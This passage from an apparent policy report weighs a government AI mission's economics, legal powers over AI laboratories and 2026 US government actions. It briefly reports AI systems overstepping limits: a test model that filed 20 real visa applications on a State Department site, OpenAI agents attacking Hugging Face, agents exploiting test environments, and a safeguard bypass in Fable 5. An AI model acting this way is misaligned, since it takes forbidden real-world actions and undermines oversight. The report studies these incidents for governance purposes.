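Nelson's distinction is more useful for AI than a verdict on missions in general. Training a larger model is the kind of engineering problem that missions have solved, but companies are already doing it with their own money. Getting good results from AI in schools and courts is the kind of problem Nelson thought missions solve badly. Learning to control very capable systems falls between the two, because most people share the aim but nobody yet has a reliable method. A government that made this its mission could pay for several approaches at once, as the Army did to produce material for the atomic bomb. It would have to decide beforehand who may declare the problem solved, because the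 head of the laboratory and a president who wanted quick results would both be tempted to do so too early.

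## What past missions returned and what an AI mission would cost

Economists have tried to measure what public missions usually return, which hand-picked cases cannot show. This is difficult mainly because governments tend to give research money to places and technologies that look promising, and those might have prospered without it. Three pairs of economists have dealt with this problem in different ways, and they disagree about how far the benefits spread.

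### Wartime research and later inventions

During the Second World War the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Vannevar Bush headed, paid firms and universities to work on radar, penicillin, jet propulsion and the early stages of the atomic bomb. It signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the federal government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents.

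Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, linked these contracts to patent records. For each technology in each county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the main radar laboratory, they calculated the share of patents that OSRD had funded between 1941 and 1948. They then compared patenting from 1930 to 1970 in places with high and low shares. By 1970 the most heavily funded places were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than places without OSRD patents. In Middlesex, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and by 1965 were more than ten times their pre-war level.

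Two facts suggest that the money caused the difference. Before 1940, patenting grew at the same rate in places that later received a lot of OSRD money as in places that received little. OSRD also chose projects for their chance of helping to win the war soon, with little thought for what would sell afterwards. Other firms moved in and new ones started up, so the growth did not come mainly from OSRD's own contractors or from later federal grants.

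Comparing counties cannot show whether the United States as a whole gained, because a funded county may have attracted inventors from elsewhere. Gross and Sampat therefore also compared countries, and found that in the technologies OSRD funded most heavily, patenting after the war rose over 50% more in the United States than in Britain and France. This suggests a national gain, although Britain and France might have fallen behind anyway because the war had damaged their economies. Patent counts also don't measure the value of inventions, so these results do not give a return per dollar.

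The benefits were shared unequally. Senator Harley Kilgore complained during the war that OSRD favoured big companies and a few universities, and let many contractors keep the patents. Gross and Sampat think his worry about concentration was justified, because the same clusters that made the programme a success widened the gaps between regions.

### The space race and local growth

Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, studied manufacturing during and after the space race. NASA gave contracts to firms that already had useful skills, and such firms might have grown without it. Kantor and Whalley needed a measure of those skills that did not depend on NASA's choices, and they found one in the CIA's files. As their 2023 working paper explains, they proceeded as follows:

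1. They used declassified CIA assessments of Soviet space technology to list what a space programme needed.
2. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies, which showed which industries in which counties already had the skills.
3. They compared the growth of those industries with that of others, before and after the race began, using data on large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

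Before the space race, the two groups had grown at nearly the same rate. Afterwards, the industries with space skills grew 35% to 50% more in employment, output and capital, Kantor explains in *Technological spillovers* (2025), an American Economic Association podcast interview. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, nor did neighbouring counties. The favoured firms grew larger without becoming noticeably more productive, and the effects were not much greater by the early 1990s.

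Kantor and Whalley also estimated a fiscal multiplier, the amount by which output rises for each dollar the government spends. They put it at about 0.3, so each dollar spent on the space programme added about 30 cents to local output. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. The working paper had put the multiplier at 1.6, so neither estimate deserves much confidence. On both estimates, though, space spending stimulated the economy no more than ordinary government spending did.

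These figures may miss some benefits because they leave out NASA's own research centres, its grants to universities, and any gains abroad or outside manufacturing. Kantor attributes the weak spillovers to the nature of Apollo's work, which mostly combined existing ideas and developed them faster, without adding much basic knowledge. Whalley concludes that people should judge a mission by how much they value completing it, a test that is easier to apply to a Moon landing than to an AI programme with no end point.

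### Government research and national productivity

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied the whole American economy. They collected the research and development (R&D) budgets of five groups of federal agencies for 1947 to 2019 and found 257 significant changes. They read budget documents, congressional reports and newspapers to learn why politicians made each change. They excluded 46 changes that responded to recessions, inflation or similar short-term problems, because those problems could themselves affect productivity. They also controlled for earlier productivity, private research and technology share prices, in case politicians had been funding fields that were about to advance quickly.

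The main outcome studied is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. When a change in non-defence budgets raised the stock of government R&D by 1%, productivity rose by about 0.2%, mostly 8 to 15 years later. On these estimates, government research accounts for about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the war.

Fieldhouse and Mertens put the yearly return on non-defence research at 140% to 210%. At their preferred figure of 171%, an extra dollar of research capital adds $1.71 to GDP every year. Research loses about 16% of its value a year as it becomes outdated, so the government must keep replacing it. At a 7% annual discount rate, maintaining one dollar of research capital forever costs 1 + 0.16/0.07, or $3.29. The benefits are worth 1.71/0.07, or $24.43, which is about $7.40 for every dollar spent.

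They could not establish whether defence research raises or lowers productivity. Secrecy may keep its discoveries from spreading, and more of the money goes to developing products than to basic research. They also cite work by Enrico Moretti and colleagues that found benefits from defence research across rich countries, so the question remains open. But a secret AI laboratory with military priorities would resemble defence research more than medical research, so its supporters should not assume it would earn the 171% return.

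Fieldhouse and Mertens repeated their analysis using only changes in NASA's budget, and again found that productivity rose by about 0.2%. This seems to contradict Kantor and Whalley. The results may differ because some benefits, such as better computers that every firm could buy, reached the whole country. Kantor and Whalley would miss these because they compare places with one another, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens compare the country with its own past.

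The national comparison also has a weakness, because there is only one United States and its largest budget changes came close together, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the country was also gaining new roads, universities and private laboratories. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave those years out, their estimate becomes much less certain. Kantor and Whalley's evidence that Apollo did little for its contractors' neighbours is therefore stronger than the evidence for a wider national benefit, which is plausible but hard to measure.

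### Why an average says little about one AI programme

Matt Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the average return on all research does not show whether government research does better or worse than the rest. Similarly, the average return on government research does not show how a single programme will do. Suppose a government funds ten projects at $1 billion each, and one returns $20 billion while the other nine return nothing. The average return is $2 for every dollar, but a government that funded only one of the ten, chosen at random, would have a 90% chance of losing its entire $1 billion.

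If economists then studied only the successful project, they would report a return of $20 for every dollar. Research on missions is prone to this error because failed missions attract less study. Fieldhouse and Mertens avoid much of the problem by including every large budget change at the agencies they cover, whatever the money achieved. Gross and Sampat include OSRD's failures, such as synthetic penicillin, but OSRD itself is famous because so much of its work succeeded. Their figures on new companies also cover only those that survived until 1980, although they adjust for when each was founded. Projects such as Japan's Fifth Generation seldom receive such analysis, so the published returns on missions are probably too high.

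Most of an AI programme's budget would go on chips and buildings, which the national accounts mostly record as equipment and structures, not as research. The 171% return therefore does not apply to that spending. For comparison, Fieldhouse and Mertens cite an official estimate of a 12.4% return on public infrastructure.

AI models also become outdated much faster than most research. If a model lost all its value within a year but otherwise earned the same gross return, the benefit would fall from about $7.40 to $1.60 for every dollar spent. The usual benefits would also take years to arrive. In a follow-up, *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens expect that if Congress fully funded the research increases it authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, productivity would rise by 0.2% to 0.4% after seven years or more. That may be an excellent investment, but it would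 come too late to justify a programme meant to win a race in two or three years.

The best reply to this caution is that AI, unlike a rocket, has uses in almost every industry, so an AI mission could return far more than Apollo did. It would do so only if the state released the model and companies did not produce an equally good one at about the same time.

### The price of an "AI Manhattan Project"

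*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large a model the United States could train if the government pooled private companies' chips and spent the same share of GDP on it as on its most famous missions. Berg and Ho did the work for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They assume that the money and political support are available and focus on the physical limits.

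The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, which Berg and Ho convert to $122 billion a year. NASA's whole budget peaked at 0.8%, or $244 billion. Apollo took about half of that, so its share of GDP was close to the Manhattan Project's.

Berg and Ho measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. An H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ of these a second for each dollar it costs. They assume that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware, and that chips improve by 30% a year. The chips then train one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. They run at 40% of their top speed, but a less precise form of arithmetic doubles that speed. This gives:

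0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new model would use about 5,700 times as much compute. If spending matched the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the new model would use half that amount.

As a check, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales in the United States and got the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline estimate, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, lies between the two results. It is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for Grok 3, the largest model they knew of. They thought a national project could reach this size by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than on the existing trend.

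Electricity seemed less of an obstacle. Berg and Ho estimate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, compared with an average of 5.7 for New York City. Developers were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could give a project priority under the Defense Production Act. The generating capacity might cost about $8 billion, far less than the chips. But the 7.4-gigawatt estimate depends heavily on newer chips using less power. At full load, 27 million actual H100s and their cooling would need about 38 gigawatts.

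Berg and Ho acknowledge several other reasons they may be too optimistic. A war over Taiwan could prompt a national project and also cut off its supply of chips. The project's chip order could be large enough to push up prices. Researchers also have to run smaller experiments before a very large training run, and money cannot shorten all of them.

Their finding about pooling the country's AI chips matters more now than it did in 2025. They estimate that pooling alone would give the largest developer four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. The government could therefore get about half of the two-year acceleration using only the chips companies were already buying.

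### Public missions and private spending

Companies have since greatly increased their spending. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

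The table uses the GDP of about $30.5 trillion that Berg and Ho's conversion implies. The economy has grown since, but another $1 trillion would add only $4 billion to a budget of 0.4% of GDP.

| Spending | Share of US GDP | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute, at its rate in late 2026 | 0.13% | $40 billion |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $122 billion |
| Apollo, peak year | About 0.4% | About $122 billion |
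| All of NASA, peak year | 0.8% | $244 billion |
| US investment in AI infrastructure, early 2026 | 1.4% | $427 billion |
| Four companies' planned investment, 2026 | 2.4% | $725 billion |

The four companies therefore planned to invest about six times as much as a modern Manhattan Project would cost in its peak year. Three years of spending at NASA's peak share would come to $732 billion, slightly more than the companies' plans for 2026 alone. The 1.4% for AI infrastructure is a fairer comparison, because some of the companies' money goes to warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and data centres abroad. That is still three and a half times the Manhattan Project's share.

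Adjusting only for inflation makes the old missions look much cheaper. NASA's 1966 budget comes to about $51 billion in 2021 dollars, and the whole Manhattan Project comes to $24 billion, the figure the Foundation for American Innovation used. Share of GDP better measures the sacrifice the country made, because the American economy was much smaller then.

### Building, buying or taking over

A state could build its own frontier laboratory without outspending the whole industry, because companies need much of their compute to serve customers. On the figures above, $122 billion a year is three times what Anthropic was spending on compute in late 2026, so the US government could pay for a leading laboratory with a budget comparable to those of past missions. But it would have to keep increasing that budget. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and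 at that rate it would exceed $122 billion within a year.

Smaller countries would find this much harder. A country with a GDP of $2.5 trillion, somewhat larger than Canada's, would raise $10 billion a year by spending 0.4% of GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak share. By Berg and Ho's method, one year's money would have bought enough chips in 2025 for a training run three times the size of Grok 3's. But the largest runs had been growing fourfold a year, and at that rate they would pass that size in about ten months. Matching Anthropic's present spending on compute alone would take 1.6% of GDP every year, four times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

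Buying access is cheaper because other customers share the cost of development, but for the same reason the state gets only the decision rights the seller will grant. A government could also rent data centres and train its own model. If chips last four years, as Berg and Ho assume in valuing existing hardware, a 100-day run uses about 7% of their life. For the $732 billion project, that is about $50 billion, before electricity, the owners' profit and compensation for the customers who would have to wait. Renting therefore suits a state that wants a single very large model better than a state that wants to stay at the frontier. It would also leave the model weights in data centres the state did not design and might not be able to secure.

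Taking over existing capacity is the quickest way to a very large project. Berg and Ho count three years of spending from 2025, so a government that started buying new chips at the end of 2026 would not finish until late 2029. Seizing the laboratories would not provide enough compute, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* describes how much was outside the leading laboratories. The government would also need data centres that belong to cloud companies and serve thousands of other businesses.

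Owners of AI hardware would expect compensation, and the likely amount has grown quickly. In mid-2025 Berg and Ho valued all the American hardware suitable for AI training at about $99 billion after depreciation, less than a modern Manhattan Project would spend in its peak year. By early 2026 companies were investing more than four times Berg and Ho's figure in AI infrastructure every year, although this also covered buildings and networks.

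Berg and Ho's project would use 27 million chips, about a quarter of the 100 million that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected would exist worldwide by December 2027. Hospitals, banks and software firms would otherwise have used those chips. These organisations and their customers would face higher prices and delayed work, so much of the project's cost would never appear in the government's budget.

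## How the US government has used its powers over private laboratories

A government that wanted those data centres, or the laboratories that use them, would need legal authority as well as money. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that a president may seize private property only if the Constitution or an act of Congress allows it, and that neither did.

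Courts now rely mainly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, which sorts presidential actions into three groups:

1. When Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. When Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result depends on the circumstances.
3. When the action conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is at its lowest, and he must rely on the Constitution alone.

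Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group because Congress had provided other ways to deal with such disputes. A president's seizure of an AI laboratory today would probably fall into the second or third group, since Congress has never authorised one.

### The statutes and their limits

The Defense Production Act is the closest thing the US government has to a general power over private firms. Congress must renew most of it every few years. The last column covers its application to AI, which its drafters did not have in mind.

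| Title | Power | Possible use on a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| I | Puts government orders ahead of other customers' and allocates scarce goods and services | Getting access to a model first, or directing chips to one developer |
| II | Let the president requisition property; lapsed in 1953 | None |
| III | Offers loans, grants and purchase commitments to expand production | Paying for secure data centres |
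| VII | Collects information from firms, and protects approved agreements between competitors from antitrust law | Requiring reports on training runs, or letting laboratories agree on safety rules |

In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to require reports on powerful models and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the executive order behind this requirement in January 2025. Title I of the Act gives the government a stronger power, to make firms accept and prioritise its orders, but the rules let a firm reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who refuses its usual terms of sale. If a laboratory limits the use of its model only by contract, the government could argue that it is ordering an existing product. But if the laboratory has trained the model to refuse certain tasks, the government would have a much weaker claim, because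 a model without those refusals would be a new product.

Even a lawful seizure would be expensive. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, which courts normally set at market value. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property, so model weights probably would be too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that a federal appeals court noted in September 2026 that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion. That is more than seven times what a modern Manhattan Project would cost in its peak year. Owners have a weaker claim when the government only restricts what they do with their property. Courts then weigh the financial loss, the owners' reasonable expectations and the nature of the restriction, and a short ban on releasing a model would seldom require compensation.

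Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends chips, software or technical knowledge abroad, or shares some of these with foreigners in the United States. The department can impose the requirement on a single company by unannounced letter, and Congress has exempted most of these decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging an agency in court. Export controls are therefore quick to impose and hard to contest, but they are a poor basis for keeping a model from Americans because they concern foreigners' access.

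The government can also refuse to buy a laboratory's products. Two statutes go further and let officials exclude a supplier from sensitive systems as a "supply chain risk", which also stops other contractors from using its products in work on those systems.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2011) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same acts, or extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
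| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The appeals court for the District of Columbia (D.C.) Circuit, within 60 days of notice, as Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains |

The differences in wording decided much of the Anthropic case.

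### The five actions of 2026

| Action | Legal basis | Who decided | What the government published | Review open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of Anthropic, February–March | Both supply-chain statutes; none for part of it | Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | Two social-media posts; the full reasons emerged in court | Two federal courts |
| Pre-release testing order, June | The president's authority over federal agencies | Trump | The order, but not the classified tests | Little, because companies take part voluntarily |
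| Fable 5 restriction, about 18 days | Unclear | Several agencies and the White House | No evidence for its claim, according to Anthropic | A lawsuit in principle, but too slow to help |
| White House Accord, 29 September | None needed | Trump and the companies | The commitments | None in court |
| Super Intelligence Force, from October | The president's authority to organise his staff | Trump; Jay Clayton leads it | Announcements and voluntary guidance | None until it makes a binding decision |

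### Anthropic's two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the best account of the dispute, drawing on emails, sworn statements and the government's own file. The military had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it agreed to pay the company up to $200 million over two years to bring AI into more of its work. The contract terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Before the dispute, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had not treated these limits as a security risk, and it had granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

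That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the limits. The threats conflicted because they treated Anthropic as both too dangerous to use and too valuable to lose.

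Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that depended on them up to six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. The formal decision followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Michael was the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei and written the government's assessment of the risk.

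### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged each designation in the court its statute required. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that § 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. It also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand.

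The government's procedure was poor even by its own rules. Its entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the decision. The department's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measure was available, but he did not discuss any. The memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access or alter a model once the military had installed it. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. They also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic.

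Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that § 4713 does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic had "manipulated" the product in the statute's sense by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

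The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible because the statutes are worded differently, and Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with the California decision on that point. The courts' views of the facts are harder to reconcile. The California judge saw retaliation for criticism, while the D.C. majority saw a contract dispute and noted that the department had kept dealing with Anthropic through years of public advocacy. The California judge also found no emergency that could excuse the lack of a hearing, whereas the D.C. majority accepted that officials had to act quickly and could hear the company afterwards.

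Anthropic has won a permanent injunction against one designation, but the other remains in force, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

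### Whether the government was right

The government has a good argument that a company should not decide how an elected government fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. case. A commander who learns mid-operation that the software will not do a lawful task may lose lives, however honourable the supplier's reasons. The government also argued that ending only its own contract would leave Claude in other contractors' products.

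This justifies a customer changing suppliers, and perhaps telling its contractors to do the same for military work, but not telling them to stop using Claude for payroll or telling civilian agencies to drop it. Voters and Congress had not chosen the uses in dispute either. The phrase "all lawful uses" leaves the limits to existing law, and Anthropic complained that the law had not caught up with AI. Congress could have settled the matter by legislating on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. Because it had not, a company and a cabinet secretary were each trying to set the rules through a contract.

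The D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713 could reach far beyond this case. *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (National Law Review) gives the example of a software firm that can cut off customers who don't pay. Officials could call the firm a supply-chain risk because it could deny the government access. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that they could do the same to any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions they disliked. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, also objects to the ruling's breadth and the uncertainty it creates for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading all of them are open to designation. Officials must still find that exclusion is necessary, but the D.C. Circuit let them meet that requirement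 by preferring a "clean break" to a system-by-system review.

The exclusion only partly met the democratic conditions set out earlier. One statute provided a mandate for excluding Anthropic from military systems, but the wider boycott had no mandate. The government did badly at giving public reasons, because Anthropic had to sue to learn the factual basis for its designation. A judge did review the file and stopped part of what the government had done. But a final ruling from either court took about six months, and few companies could have afforded to wait that long.

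### The June order

After that dispute, the administration wanted earlier access to new models. It withdrew its first draft of an executive order in late May and issued a slightly different version in June. The Cairo Review describes the result as state access without formal state control. The review before release is voluntary, lasts 30 days, uses classified tests and protects commercial secrets.

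The order directs federal agencies and puts no duty on companies, so it needs no new statute and gives companies little to contest. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and continuous consultation, whatever the order says. A laboratory that had watched the government exclude Anthropic might hesitate to refuse. In the Anthropic case, the California court could review Hegseth's post because it imposed immediate legal consequences, but a judge has nothing to overturn when an official merely hints that refusal would be unwise.

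The main defence of the order is speed. Congress might need years to pass a licensing law, while officials could start testing models within weeks. Classified tests also make sense for some dangers, since a published test of whether a model can attack a particular system would tell attackers where to look. But the government could still publish who runs the tests, which kinds of danger they cover and how many models have been tested.

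The federal testing centre, which earlier sections called CAISI, is a weak safeguard at present. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to match Trump's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. Its $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said anonymously that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, but it could also mean that scientists clear unwelcome findings with the president's staff before anyone else sees them.

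### The Fable 5 restriction

Soon after the order, the government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, for about 18 days. Anthropic said officials had given no evidence or details of the alleged way around the model's safeguards. It maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions.

The Cairo Review says the agencies that improvised the decision probably included the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), but it could not establish who had the authority to make it. The legal basis may have been export controls, which Commerce administers, but these would not easily explain a restriction on American users. The Defense Production Act fits less well because its main power is to make firms supply things rather than stop supplying them.

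This case has the strongest defence of the five. If the bypass worked, every day of delay gave attackers more time, and publishing the evidence would have shown them how to use it. A short, reversible pause also does little harm if officials turn out to be wrong. These are good reasons to act before a hearing, but they don't justify leaving the legal basis unclear. Officials could have named the statute without revealing anything about the software fault, and published a summary once the danger had passed.

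Courts are too slow for such cases. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days, from 11 March to 8 April, to deny Anthropic's emergency motion against the supply-chain designation. On that timetable, a ruling on the Fable 5 restriction would have come after the restriction had ended. A workable law might let a named official stop a release for a week, require a judge with security clearance to approve any extension, and make the official report publicly within a few months.

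Amazon's cloud business reportedly raised the alarm. Warnings from cloud companies are valuable because these companies can notice misuse that a ministry would miss, but Amazon also sells its own models while renting computing capacity to competing laboratories. If such a company can privately prompt a government restriction, the developer needs to know at least that somebody has independently checked the claim.

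### The Accord

On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced a voluntary agreement. According to NDTV Profit, the signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Press reports said the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. MeriTalk (2026) gives the document's full name as the White House Accord on Superintelligence Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities, and notes that Trump called its principles "morally binding".

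Nobody can sue to enforce a moral obligation, and Congress did not help set the terms. A broken promise might still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers about their own practices, as it has over privacy policies. But the promise would have to be specific. It is easy to tell whether a company has commissioned an annual audit it promised, but a promise of "strong internal controls" is almost impossible to break.

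The Accord's advantages were that it took effect at once and got competitors to accept the same commitments. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, accepts that self-regulation can be effective but says that security and public trust also require work with the government and others. An outside audit would give the public a reason to trust a company only if someone other than that company received the findings.

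### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force in a social-media post on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, and Emil Michael. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to submit recommendations, so they are due in February 2027.

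An incident gave the Force its first task within days. Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing, which was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form, had found the real one on a State Department website. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August, none of which the department processed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the Force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, the Force asked Michael to design the reporting process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

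The president can set up such a group and tell federal agencies to cooperate with it, but he cannot impose a new legal duty on companies just by announcing it. Clayton said on 17 October that people want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that the Force was considering mandatory reporting. The Force would need a new statute to require reports, or an existing power such as the information-gathering part of the Defense Production Act.

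So far the government has published only advice. On 16 October three federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for laboratories that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices introduce the term "SI control incident" for significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that break its operator's rules or safeguards. The visa applications would probably count, but an attack that a human hacker tricked the agent into carrying out would not. A shared definition is useful because without one each company would decide for itself what to report. Under the practices, laboratories should assume that agents will find and exploit any weakness in their test environments, limit what each agent can reach, and resume work after an incident only when the leadership is satisfied that it is safe.

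Reporting an incident does not ensure that anyone investigates it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* cites the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. California officials said the attack fell below the threshold of the state's reporting law. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Unless the new federal process includes one, the public will have to rely on the company's own account of its failure.

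Michael's role is a separate problem because he negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the assessment that called it hostile, and will now design the system through which it must report its mistakes. Even if he is completely fair, the company has reason to fear that a report will be used against it. Aviation regulators have reduced a similar fear among pilots by letting them report many errors to a separate agency, with some protection from punishment.

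Trump's task force may still recommend a proper law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs of support in both parties for mandatory incident reports to Congress and for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Even in the new Congress, overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a bill that Trump opposed would need many Republican votes. He might find it easier to accept a proposal from his own task force.

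### Whether a seized laboratory would still work

None of these actions came close to a seizure. If the government took over a laboratory, it would get the computers, the weights and the records, but it could not make the staff stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Truman could expect the steel mills to keep producing in 1952 because he left their managers in charge and their workers had no similar jobs to go to, whereas AI researchers have many other jobs open to them.

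In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory who writes as jhallard imagines what would follow if the government forced a laboratory to remove a model's refusals. The laboratory obeys but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave, and others spend months taking over systems that only those people understood. Investors start to worry about political interference, so the laboratory struggles to pay for the computing capacity it has already ordered. The government then rescues it in exchange for board seats and more classified work. This slows the laboratory further, and the government ends up in control of a laboratory that has fallen behind.

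This is a thought experiment about a company that resists, and the author chose each step, but some of the premises are well founded. There is no reliable recipe for building a frontier model, so only a few people have much of the knowledge, many of whom are already too rich for a pay rise to keep them. According to the essay, Meta hired leading researchers for tens of millions of dollars each and did not return to the frontier.

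How much this matters depends on what the government wants. The evidence in the Anthropic case showed that an installed model doesn't degrade on its own, so a state with the weights and enough engineers to run them could keep using today's system for years. That might be enough for translation, logistics or paperwork. In cyber operations, the seized model would lose much of its value within months, because a rival's newer model could find weaknesses that the old one misses. Staff would also matter less if AI systems took over most of the research, but someone would still have to judge whether the work was sound.

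Staff might also react differently to a seizure during a war, or to one that most of them thought necessary. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos and gave government agencies access to it for defensive work even after the Pentagon had called the company a security risk. A government that needs a laboratory's next model as well as its current one therefore has a practical reason to bargain first, whatever powers a court would let it use.

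## Public AI programmes in democracies

Most democratic governments pay universities and companies to build models, or provide them with computers, rather than seizing a laboratory or founding one at the frontier. The table describes six such programmes. The American entry dates from November 2026, and the others from early 2026 or before.

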